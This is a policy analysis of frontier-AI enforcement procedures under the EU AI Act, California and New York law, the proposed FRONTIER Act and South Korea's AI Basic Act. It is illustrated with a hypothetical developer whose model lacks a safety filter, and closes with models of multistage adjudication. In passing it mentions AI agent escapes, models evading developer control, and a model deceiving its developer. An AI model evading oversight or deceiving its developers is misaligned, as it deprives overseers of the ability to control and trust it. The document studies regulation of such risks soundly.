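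Pellgrave might offer to switch on the filter and report all future test runs. The Commission could accept the offer in the second month of the case, without establishing whether P-2 had seen the answer to the eighth disputed task. At the FEC, a settlement needs four votes, and the agency is not obliged to attempt one until it has found probable cause. The European route is faster, but it leaves open whether there was a breach, so other developers learn less from it.

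The penalty for breaking a commitment is less clear than it should be. Article 101 allows fines for disobeying a measure the Commission requested, but it does not mention commitments a company offered. The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings if a company breaks its commitment. The Commission might then have to prove the original infringement, which the FEC does not have to do when a respondent breaks a conciliation agreement.

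### Interim measures before a case opens

Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, because even a quick request for measures would be too slow if, for example, a model were helping people attack hospitals. The case must be urgent due to a risk of serious damage to health, to safety requirements or to another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, which means that the evidence appears to show a breach before the company has fully answered it. The available measures include preventing a model from reaching the market.

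The two logs and the missing filter might support a prima facie finding against Pellgrave, and the Commission would not have to resolve the argument about the eighth task first. It would still have to show urgency, for instance with evidence that criminals were already using P-2. An emergency order would be hard to justify if the breach had gone on for months without apparent harm.

The wording "including preventing" suggests that the Commission can make other orders, which might include a narrow one to preserve P-2's April weights. But the Commission would have to meet the same test as for a ban, and the likely loss of evidence is not in itself a risk of serious damage to health or safety.

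The regulation sets no limit on how long an interim measure may last and no deadline for the Commission to open proceedings afterwards. The company's main protection is the right to prompt review under Article 94, which applies a rule from product safety law. Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to treat it as an infringement of the Act or as a refusal to comply with a measure under Article 93.

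A company might also challenge the Commission's power to impose emergency bans. The Act requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fine proceedings, but that provision does not mention emergency bans. Pellgrave could argue that the Commission gave itself a new power in rules that were supposed to be procedural. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model, so Article 5(3) only regulates the urgent use of an existing power. This reply seems reasonable for a model that is already on sale, but it is weaker for one that has never been released, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models still in testing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction*.

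### From the opening of proceedings to a fine

The Commission may open formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. The regulation sets no standard of proof for opening them, and doing so gives the Commission no new investigative powers, since it can already request information, test models and request measures. By early December 2026 it had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened proceedings against them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

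If the Commission still believes it has a case, it sends the company its preliminary findings, which set out the suspected infringements. The company has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission's draft of March 2026 set a minimum of 14 days, according to the law firm CMS in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Before the deadline, the company can ask for more time, and the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the case. The Commission may ignore late submissions.

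The reply may be at most 50 pages long. An annex to the regulation specifies the font size and margins and allows no more than 4,700 characters per page, which limits the reply to 235,000 characters. Annexes to the reply that contain evidence do not count towards the limit unless the company uses them to continue its argument. This should be enough space for a frontier developer to defend itself. The 21-day deadline is likely to be the tighter constraint, particularly if Pellgrave wants to repeat the Commission's tests.

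Pellgrave can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A limited group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file, but they cannot show it to Pellgrave's employees. The outside group has one week to ask the Commission to give Pellgrave a less sensitive version of a particular document. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold documents even from the outside group. The file excludes the internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel.

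These rules could cause trouble when the main evidence is a test of a model. Pellgrave's own engineers may be best able to spot a mistake in the Commission's hacking tasks, but the Commission will want to keep the tasks secret so that it can reuse them. The regulation does not address this conflict directly. Outside technical experts are a reasonable compromise if, within a few weeks, Pellgrave can find suitable ones and teach them how P-2 works.

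The restrictions apply to the contents of the file. The Implementing Regulation has no equivalent of the FEC's ban on disclosing that a case exists, so the Commission can warn P-2's customers as long as it protects confidential information.

After the reply, the Commission either closes the proceedings or adopts a decision. To impose a fine it must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and that it did at least one of the following:

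- infringed the relevant provisions of the AI Act
- failed to answer a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million. If Pellgrave's turnover was €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 contains no such reduction. A lower maximum would let a company gain by hiding evidence of a serious breach and paying the smaller fine.

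The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the company has made. Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which usually accumulate for each day a company fails to comply, but it sets no rate for them and expressly authorises only fines. A developer that kept an unsafe model on the market could therefore face one large fine instead of daily penalties.

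### Limitation periods and closed cases

The Implementing Regulation gives the Commission five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the period starts when it stops. The five years restart with any step the Commission takes in its investigation or proceedings, including a request for information or for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue, or the opening of proceedings. The period ends after ten years at the latest, not counting time the Court of Justice spends considering a challenge to the Commission's decision. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and certain steps restart that period too.

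Ten years is more than 70 times as long as a typical leading model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. The long period protects the Commission from a company that hides a breach or tries to outlast an investigation, but it puts no pressure on the Commission to finish while people are still using the model.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine after opening proceedings, it must adopt a decision to close them. If the case began with a downstream provider's complaint, that provider may comment before the decision. The Commission can later reopen the case, for example if requested measures prove ineffective, the company breaks a binding commitment, the decision to close rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or the systemic risks that the model poses at EU level change significantly.

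The last ground suits AI unusually well because a model's risk can change even when its weights do not. Suppose the Commission closes the case because P-2 proves mediocre at hacking, and six months later Pellgrave connects it to software that lets it run attacks for days without supervision. The Commission can then return to the evidence it already holds.

The regulation is less clear about what happens if Pellgrave replaces P-2 with P-3. It refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and does not define when an updated model becomes a different one, so Pellgrave could argue that P-3 is a new model and that the Commission must start again. A legislator copying this rule should extend it to later versions and successors that share the risk at issue.

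### How the steps compare with the American findings

| EU step | What the Commission or panel needs | Closest US finding | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | "Reason to suspect" a risk, and a majority of the panel | Reason to believe, at the FEC | It concerns the model's risk or classification, and no power depends on it |
| Request for information | A need for the information to assess compliance | None | The closest equivalent is the FTC's power to demand evidence before it accuses anyone |
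| Model evaluation | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | None | A gap in the evidence can justify it, however weak the suspicion |
| Requested risk reduction | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern | Probable cause, loosely | The company may have broken no rule |
| Interim measure | Urgency and a prima facie finding of infringement | Reason to believe, when the FTC seeks an injunction | The Commission makes the order itself |
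| Opening of proceedings | No stated standard | Reason to believe, at the FEC | The Commission already has its investigative powers |
| Preliminary findings | No stated standard | Probable cause, at the FEC | The company replies afterwards |
| Fine | A finding of intentional or negligent infringement | None | The FEC must normally ask a court for a penalty |

The Commission's procedure differs most from the FEC's in the middle of a case. The FEC votes on probable cause after the respondent replies, whereas the Commission issues its preliminary findings before the reply, so they are closer to the general counsel's brief than to the vote. After the reply, the Commission's next formal step can be a fine, so it doesn't have to decide whether its case still holds before considering the penalty. Requiring an intermediate finding at that point would add perhaps a few weeks. The delay would be worthwhile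 in a case that depended on a disputed test, because a public finding against a frontier developer is hard to undo even if a court later cancels the fine.

For the first half of a case, however, the European design is better than the FEC's because it attaches conditions mainly to individual powers. The Commission can therefore ask for a test log without meeting the standard for a ban.

### One body that investigates and decides

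Critics could fairly object that the same institution gathers the evidence, makes the accusation and imposes the fine. The AI Act's text gives little basis for rebutting this. Under the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*, every reference to the AI Office is legally a reference to the Commission, so consulting the AI Office and then the Commission would not provide a check.

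Outside bodies and experts take part in the procedure, but none of them can stop the Commission from issuing a fine. The scientific panel votes on alerts, the AI Board must be told before an evaluation, and independent experts may carry it out. The regulation lets the developer reply in writing but does not provide for an oral hearing or a hearing officer, the official who settles procedural disputes in the Commission's competition cases.

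The strongest check, review by the Court of Justice, comes at the end. Article 101 gives the Court "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so the judges can cancel, reduce or increase them. American appeals courts have less power over the FTC, because they must accept its factual findings if evidence supports them. But the Court's unlimited jurisdiction covers only decisions that fix a fine, so it does not help Pellgrave while an interim measure keeps P-2 off the market. A few lost months could cost the company more than the fine.

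The objection is therefore most serious for interim measures and withdrawals. A Commission official with no part in the investigation could approve those orders within a day or two. This modest change would not slow down requests for information, which harm an innocent company much less.

### Dialogue and delay

A company may be willing to prolong talks with the AI Office while its model remains on sale. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, other companies will conclude that the Office does not want a confrontation.

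The text makes it difficult for a company to force such a delay. Dialogue is optional at every stage, and only the AI Office can start it. No rule suspends a deadline or blocks a request for information while talks continue. The invitation to dialogue restarts the limitation period, so Pellgrave gains nothing by stalling in the hope that the period will expire. The only fixed minimum periods for the company to respond are the 10 working days before an ordinary corrective measure and the 21 days after preliminary findings. In principle, a simple case could go from a request for information to a fine within two or three months.

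Nothing requires the Commission to move that quickly, though. It can let a dialogue continue without a decision, and the AI Act doesn't give complainants a right to sue over inaction like the one they have when the FEC fails to act within 120 days. A shortage of staff may be a larger cause of delay. According to Christoph, the unit that oversees systemic-risk models is small, and a report by the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. He also notes that none of the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, led to a fine in the first year.

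A deadline for each dialogue would help, perhaps 30 days, with one extension if the company has already put a temporary safeguard in place. Pellgrave could then discuss the eighth task while P-2 ran behind the filter.

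## The procedures in US and South Korean law on frontier developers

In California and New York, the attorney general investigates a frontier developer under powers that apply to businesses in general, and can then sue without making a formal finding. American states have no equivalent of the European Commission's preliminary findings, so a judge may be the first person outside the attorney general's office to weigh the evidence. Congress is considering bills that would add some federal stages, and South Korea already has a staged procedure with very small fines.

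### California

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer owes a civil penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a statement the law forbids, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

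California's penalty clause gives companies no cure period, or time to fix a breach and avoid the penalty. It also doesn't cover smaller developers. California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but one with annual revenue of $400 million would owe nothing under the clause for failing to do so.

The attorney general's powers to collect evidence come from older law. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, subpoena documents and witnesses before filing a lawsuit. If a company refuses, the attorney general must ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The FTC's procedure is similar, but its commissioners must vote before the agency accuses anyone, while California leaves that decision to one elected official. The state has already sued OpenAI.

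Suppose Pellgrave's tester had written to California's attorney general about P-2's missing filter. The office could have subpoenaed the logs of both hacking tests within days and, if they supported her account, sued immediately. State attorneys general often talk to a company before suing it, because a settlement avoids a trial, but Pellgrave would have had no statutory right to reply first. The attorney general might have heard its argument about the eighth task only after the accusation was public.

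How much a formal intermediate finding would help depends on the charge. For a late incident report, it would mainly add delay. But when the charge rests on a disputed test, giving the developer ten days to comment on the evidence would do the public little harm and might stop the attorney general from bringing a charge that fails once someone searches the training data. A public lawsuit can also hurt a developer more than a $1 million penalty, particularly if the developer is trying to sell its model to banks or hospitals.

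The penalty clause doesn't provide for corrective orders, which is a more serious weakness. Pellgrave could pay $1 million for breaking its framework, perhaps another $1 million for a misleading release report, and keep running P-2 without the filter. The attorney general could probably seek an injunction under the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices generally, or make the filter a condition of settlement. A safety statute should directly provide the power to order corrections, because restoring the filter would benefit the public more than collecting the penalty.

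### New York and Illinois

On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, which takes effect about six weeks after the announcement. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit will belong to the office's Economic Justice Division and will also provide technical expertise for other investigations. The office has encouraged AI industry employees to submit complaints.

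The unit should help with the technical part of a case. Someone who understands training data could see early that Pellgrave's case depends on a single task, and ask for the right files. But the unit's staff work for the attorney general who decides whether to sue, so they are not an independent check on that decision.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office gave the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that releases a new model every few weeks could reach the higher figure quickly, unless courts count a violation as a repeat only after a judgment on an earlier one. Hochul's office also announced an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers. As a check, New York could ask the oversight office for a short written opinion before the attorney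 general sues over a technical duty.

In New York, as in California, the power to investigate comes mostly from general law. New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general subpoena businesses suspected of repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. This power is better suited to investigating a company that repeatedly misreports its tests than one that misses a single deadline.

Illinois's S.B. 315 adds evidence from outside the company by requiring annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, an overview of frontier AI rules for developers and their business partners. An auditor's report could serve some of the same purposes as a "reason to believe" finding. A bad report would give the state specific facts to investigate, and a clean one would make a weak complaint easier to reject. But the auditor has no say in whether the state sues, and at the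 recent pace, about seven models would lead Epoch AI's index between one audit and the next. An annual audit will therefore be better evidence of how a company usually behaves than of whether a particular model was safe on a given date.

Crowell & Moring argue that the three state laws together amount to a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. However, each state enforces its own law, so Pellgrave could settle with California over P-2 and still face enforcement by New York over the same missing filter. New York might also take a different view of the eighth task.

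### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would replace much of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that they released on 4 June and then split into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides companies into three groups. Every company that trains a model above the compute threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents, generally within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, would also need a safety framework and an annual outside audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue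 above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would have to hire an independent verification organisation. This private assessor, licensed by Commerce, would report at least every six months.

The bill's definition of an incident is much wider than California's. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts, and so does loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. A developer whose weights leaked would therefore have to tell the government within three days.

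For ordinary breaches, the bill follows the states in allowing a direct lawsuit. The US Attorney General can seek an injunction and up to $1 million per violation without an earlier finding by Commerce. Each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. If P-2 ran for 60 days without its filter, the maximum would be $60 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court there treated the whole period as one breach. State attorneys general who opt into the federal scheme could also sue, but their lawsuits would have to pause if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations.

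The bill would also stop states from enforcing laws that impose new obligations on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The ASSET Unit could lose its main statute on frontier models soon after starting to enforce it.

### Emergency orders

The bill sets out a staged procedure only for emergencies, and the stages determine how long the government can keep a model switched off. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk, foreseeable and material, that the model will contribute to harm above the thresholds in California's law (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The risk must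 also come from one of the listed causes, which include help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

Suppose criminals begin using P-2 against hospital networks, and on 1 June the Secretary makes a preliminary determination that it presents such a risk. The case would then go as follows.

1. The Secretary offers Pellgrave a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can skip this step but must give written reasons and offer the same chance promptly afterwards.
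2. The Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 June, and it takes effect at once. It must describe the dangerous conduct, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them.
3. Pellgrave has until 11 June to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must give it all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
4. If Pellgrave applies on the last day, the Secretary has until 11 July to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 16 July.
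5. Before it lapses, the Secretary can make a full written finding and issue a final order for 90 days. Renewing it for up to another 90 days requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Pellgrave can shorten the provisional stage by applying sooner. If it applies on 1 June, the Secretary must decide by 1 July, and the provisional order lapses within seven days of the decision. If the Secretary hasn't decided by 16 July, the provisional order ends, and a final order is no longer possible because it requires a provisional order still in force. The Secretary also cannot issue another provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts are materially different.

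The whole sequence could keep P-2 out of use for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding, and by then P-2 may have few customers left. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to stop a dangerous model even if its developer had obeyed every rule. The European Commission might struggle to do the same, because the EU's interim measures require an apparent infringement as well as danger. Conversely, the Secretary could not use this power against P-2 for lacking its filter if the model could not plausibly cause a disaster on the required scale.

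The bill deals with replacement models better than the European rules do. Unless the order provides otherwise, it covers versions of P-2 that Pellgrave makes by fine-tuning, compressing or merging it. It also covers any model that Pellgrave develops after receiving the order and trains substantially on P-2's outputs or weights. Pellgrave could not avoid the order by renaming P-2. The order would not cover a successor that Pellgrave trained separately, but the Secretary could amend the order to include it.

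A higher penalty of up to $10 million per violation, again counted daily, applies only to violations of emergency orders. Anyone who wilfully violates such an order, or directs someone else to, could also face a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison.

The Secretary makes both findings and appoints any officer who conducts the hearing, which repeats the European problem of one body acting as both investigator and judge. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require Commerce to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in making its models harder to suspend, but the idea has merit for orders lasting more than a few days. Judges already grant temporary restraining orders within hours in other kinds of cases.

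### Incident reports without subpoenas

Critics of the July bill object that it makes companies report incidents but gives no agency the power to investigate them. They compare it unfavourably with US aviation, where pilots and others report near misses through a confidential system and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena evidence when it investigates crashes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that lost control of a model would have to report it, but the official who received the report could not compel the company to hand over the logs.

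The criticism is right about the bill's text, which contains no subpoena power and no general power to demand documents. An incident report must include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and basic information about what happened. Commerce could require more by regulation, which would help it collect routine facts. But no standard form, however long, can include the questions an investigator would think to ask only after reading the answers.

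For the very largest developers, though, the government can get evidence indirectly by requiring an extra assessment. It can do this at any time to check earlier findings, see whether a company has made recommended corrections, or follow up on a significant change in risk, including after an incident. The company must give the assessor access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. Commerce and the US Attorney General can then ask for the unredacted report and its supporting material. A company that refuses access faces penalties of up to $1 million a day.

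This would help a lot in many investigations. But unlike a subpoena, it would not let the government question a former employee or demand records from the cloud company that hosted the model. The developer also hires the assessor, whose job is to judge whether safeguards are adequate, which is rather different from finding out why a manager ordered a second test.

The government could learn much less about a smaller company such as Pellgrave. Its revenue would probably make it a large developer but not a very large one, so Commerce could not order an extra assessment. The annual audit would have to describe any material departure from Pellgrave's framework, but the next audit might be ten months away. Pellgrave would not have to report a missing filter, because that is not in itself a critical safety incident. The US Attorney General could sue based on the tester's word and then use the court's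 rules to obtain the logs, but this would mean accusing the company publicly before finding out whether the accusation is true.

The federal bill also has no whistleblower provisions, so it would not protect the tester. California's ban on retaliation would probably remain in force, because the bill displaces state law only on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) establishes why a plane crashed and recommends changes, but it does not fine anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Those limits make it easier for people to speak frankly. An enforcement agency needs evidence it can use against the company, so penalty cases would still require subpoenas even if there were an AI version of the NTSB. Such a body would be most valuable after incidents where the public mainly needs to know what went wrong.

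Congress should write the power into law, whatever form it takes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major computer intrusions, had neither its own statute nor subpoena power. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. For frontier AI, the simplest remedy would be to let the Commerce Department demand documents, testimony and model snapshots after a credible report, and to let the company challenge an excessive demand in court. The July bill requires developers and assessors to keep audit reports for years, but doesn't require them to keep the model itself.

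### The November revisions and the SAFE AI Act

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Her revisions of 19 November 2026 would add corrective orders backed by penalties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the revisions would also expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules. Developers would face new disclosure and audit duties over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to create its own successors largely without people.

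The corrective orders would fill a gap in the July text. Under it, an assessor can recommend a correction, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the assessor has another seven to judge whether that response is enough. If the assessor judges it inadequate, the bill provides no ordinary order to make the company adopt the correction. The Secretary can intervene only if the risk is both imminent and catastrophic. Commerce would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill places that task among the rules for licensing assessors and sets no clear penalty for a developer that refuses.

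A corrective order would let the government require P-2's filter without claiming that P-2 might kill 50 people. But neither that power nor wider incident reporting would fully answer the complaint about subpoenas, because the official issuing the order would still need evidence that the filter was missing and that Pellgrave's framework required it. It would be sensible to give the official the power to demand specific records, then issue a short written finding with a chance for Pellgrave to reply, and then issue the order.

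Also on 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, announced in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They still have to turn the outline into a bill with enforceable clauses. Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a separate proposal. His would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing AI models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

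None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act had gone to two House committees, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* records, and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that he had not agreed to Trahan's changes and that she might proceed without him. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers but will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

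### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's procedure is more lenient, since a company that breaks a safety duty first gets a chance to correct the violation. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires companies whose models exceed a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, and to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

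Article 40 sets out the enforcement procedure. If the Ministry of Science and ICT discovers or suspects a violation, or receives a complaint, it can open a fact-finding inquiry, demand documents from the company and send officials to inspect its premises. The power to inspect premises is strong for such an early stage, and the European Commission lacks it under the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models. If the inquiry establishes a violation, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it. A company that violates the safety duties faces a fine only if it disobeys the order.

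In Pellgrave's case, the ministry could obtain the logs, find that the company had not adequately reduced P-2's risks, and order it to switch on the filter. If Pellgrave complied, the matter would end there. This procedure is quick because the company has little reason to dispute what happened in April. It also lets a developer break the rule until caught and pay nothing for the breach.

Even a company that disobeys the ministry's order faces a fine of at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000. If P-2's filter cost $3,000 a day to run, ten days of using it would cost more than the fine for leaving it off. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so companies were still within it in December 2026. A grace period makes sense while companies learn what a new law requires, but the low maximum is harder to defend. By the time a fine applies, the ministry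 has already investigated, explained the problem and told the company what to do.

### Who decides, and what they can impose

The table covers the laws of California, New York and South Korea, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill.

| Procedure | Who investigates | Findings required | What the authorities can order or obtain | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general, under general powers | No intermediate finding; a court decides whether there was a violation | A penalty through the court; the penalty clause contains no corrective order | $1 million per violation |
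| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | ASSET Unit in the attorney general's office | No intermediate finding; a court decides whether there was a violation | A penalty through the court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary breaches | US Attorney General or participating state attorneys general, with evidence from auditors and assessors | No intermediate finding; a court decides whether there was a violation | An injunction and a penalty through the court | $1 million per violation per day for most breaches |
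| FRONTIER Act, emergencies | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination, then a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or restriction for up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | A violation established by an inquiry, then disobedience of a corrective order | An order to stop or correct the violation | 30 million won |

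## What formal models say about stages, error and delay

California's attorney general can sue a frontier developer without making an intermediate finding, while the FEC must make two findings before suing. An extra stage gives the regulator another chance to drop a weak case, but it takes time and lets some violators go. Legal economists have modelled this trade-off for courts and agencies in general, and a few hypothetical numbers can show how it works for AI.

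### One hundred reports

Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports about frontier developers, and 20 of them describe real violations. In the first stage, officials compare each report with the company's framework. They refer 90 percent of the real violations and 25 percent of the innocent cases for full investigation, a total of 18 + 20 = 38 cases. In the second stage, investigators confirm 85 percent of the real violations they receive and wrongly confirm 10 percent of the innocent cases. The fractions in the table are averages over many such batches.

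| Result | Two stages | Full investigation of every report |
|---|---|---|
| Full investigations | 38 | 100 |
| Innocent cases fully investigated | 20 | 80 |
| Violations found | 15.3 | 17 |
| Wrong findings | 2 | 8 |
| Share of findings that are correct | 88% | 68% |

The first stage misses 1.7 violations and prevents six wrong findings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of error and of the investigations. Suppose a first look costs $100,000 and a full investigation $1.5 million, counting both sides' expenses. Suppose also that a wrong finding costs an innocent company $10 million, and that an order against a real violator prevents $40 million of harm. The first stage then saves $83 million on investigations and $60 million on wrong findings. The missed violations lead to $68 million of harm that orders would have prevented, so the net gain is $75 million.

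The calculation so far assumes that the first stage takes no time. Suppose the $40 million consists of $400,000 a day over the last 100 days that people would have used the model. Each day of screening then adds $6.1 million of harm from the 15.3 violations that the regulator eventually proves, and about 12 days of screening cancels the whole gain. The FEC gives respondents 15 days to reply before it can vote to investigate, which would already be too long on these figures.

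That comparison assumes the regulator has enough staff to investigate all 100 reports at once. If it can handle only 38, the others have to wait, and screening may well be the faster option too.

The case for screening also weakens as the harm grows. If each missed violation costs more than about $84 million, the first stage does more harm than good even if it takes no time. A breach that creates a one-in-ten chance of a billion-dollar accident exceeds that threshold, with an expected cost of $100 million. It is sensible to let allegations of such breaches through on weaker evidence and keep the ordinary screen for violations like late paperwork.

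### When both stages make the same mistake

The table assumes that, among guilty companies and among innocent ones, an error at the first stage makes an error at the second neither more nor less likely, so we can multiply the percentages. A reported violation has a 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5 percent chance of ending in a correct finding, and an innocent case has a 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5 percent chance of ending in a wrong one.

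Now suppose that whatever misled the officials who read the report also misleads the investigators. A full investigation of all 80 innocent cases would produce eight wrong findings. If those eight cases are all among the 20 that pass the first stage, the staged procedure also produces eight. The two real violations that officials drop may also be ones that investigators would have missed, in which case the regulator still finds 17. Its results are then the same as if it had investigated everyone, so the first stage has saved money without making the findings more accurate.

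This could happen in Pellgrave's case. The tester's complaint and the log that later confirms it describe the same test run, in which leaked answers may have inflated P-2's score. A second official who only rereads the file will probably add more delay than accuracy. Searching the training data for the answers, or retesting with rewritten tasks, would give the second stage independent evidence.

### Kaplow's rule for continuing a case

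The example also assumes a fixed number of violations. In practice, the way a regulator handles cases may influence whether a company breaks a rule. *Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow 2013) includes this effect in a general account of when an authority should drop or continue a case. *Optimal Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow 2017) models the same problem formally.

Some people in the model have an opportunity to do something harmful, and others have an opportunity to do something harmless that looks similar. Each goes ahead if the private benefit exceeds the expected cost of ending up in the legal system. That cost includes lawyers' fees and disruption as well as penalties. At each stage, the authority sees groups of cases that look alike on the evidence so far. It should continue the cases in a group only if:

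deterrence gain > chilling cost + continuation costs

The deterrence gain is the number of harmful acts prevented, multiplied by the net benefit to society of preventing each one. In Kaplow's illustration, continuing a group of cases raises the expected cost of committing a harmful act from 50 to 60. This changes the behaviour only of people whose private benefit from the act is between 50 and 60, since those with less to gain were already deterred and those with more to gain will still act. If few people are in that range, continuing the cases deters little, even when the suspects look guilty.

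Chilling cost is the equivalent loss when people give up harmless activities. For example, a developer might stop running difficult safety tests if every embarrassing score led to an investigation. Continuation costs are what both sides will spend from this point on.

The probability of guilt needed to justify an investigation should therefore vary by case. Take two allegations that are each 30 percent likely to be true. The first is that a developer filed an incident report late, which two documents can settle. The second is that a model deceived its developer, which could take months of testing to settle. The regulator should clearly check the first, but it should pursue the second only if the possible harm or the deterrent effect justifies the expense.

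Kaplow argues that the US Supreme Court's requirement that a claim be "plausible" for a civil lawsuit to proceed makes most sense when read this way. A 10 percent chance of flu can justify a vaccination, while carrying an umbrella may take a 30 percent chance of rain, and skipping a best friend's wedding takes near certainty that it has been cancelled. "Reason to believe" could work the same way. The FEC already comes close, since it considers how serious an allegation is as well as the evidence for it.

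A regulator might also argue that it should open a case because only the company has the evidence. Kaplow accepts this where violations of that type normally leave no trace outside the company, because dropping all such cases would leave almost no deterrence. But where violations usually do leave outside evidence, its absence suggests that the company is innocent. Staff misuse of an unreleased model normally leaves no outside trace, so the regulator should give considerable weight to an employee's word. Failure to publish a safety framework is visible to anyone who looks at the company's website.

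### Whether later stages should be stricter

Kaplow shows that the best evidence threshold can rise or fall from one stage to the next, depending on the case, although lawyers commonly assume that it should rise at each stage. Before an investigation, the regulator has to consider what the investigation will cost. By the end, it has spent the money, so cost is no longer a reason to stop, which favors a lower threshold. But the regulator also knows more by then and has less to gain from looking further, which favors a higher one.

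The stages also affect one another. If a strict first stage removes most cases, those that remain are usually stronger and there is more need for deterrence, so the second stage can let cases through more easily. If later decision-makers accept almost anything, the first stage should be stricter. But if they reject nearly everything, the first stage should not necessarily be looser, because opening more cases may waste money. For example, if judges won't trust tests of AI models, a regulator gains little by launching many investigations that depend on those tests. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, makes the general point that examining each issue in isolation can obscure how they fit together.

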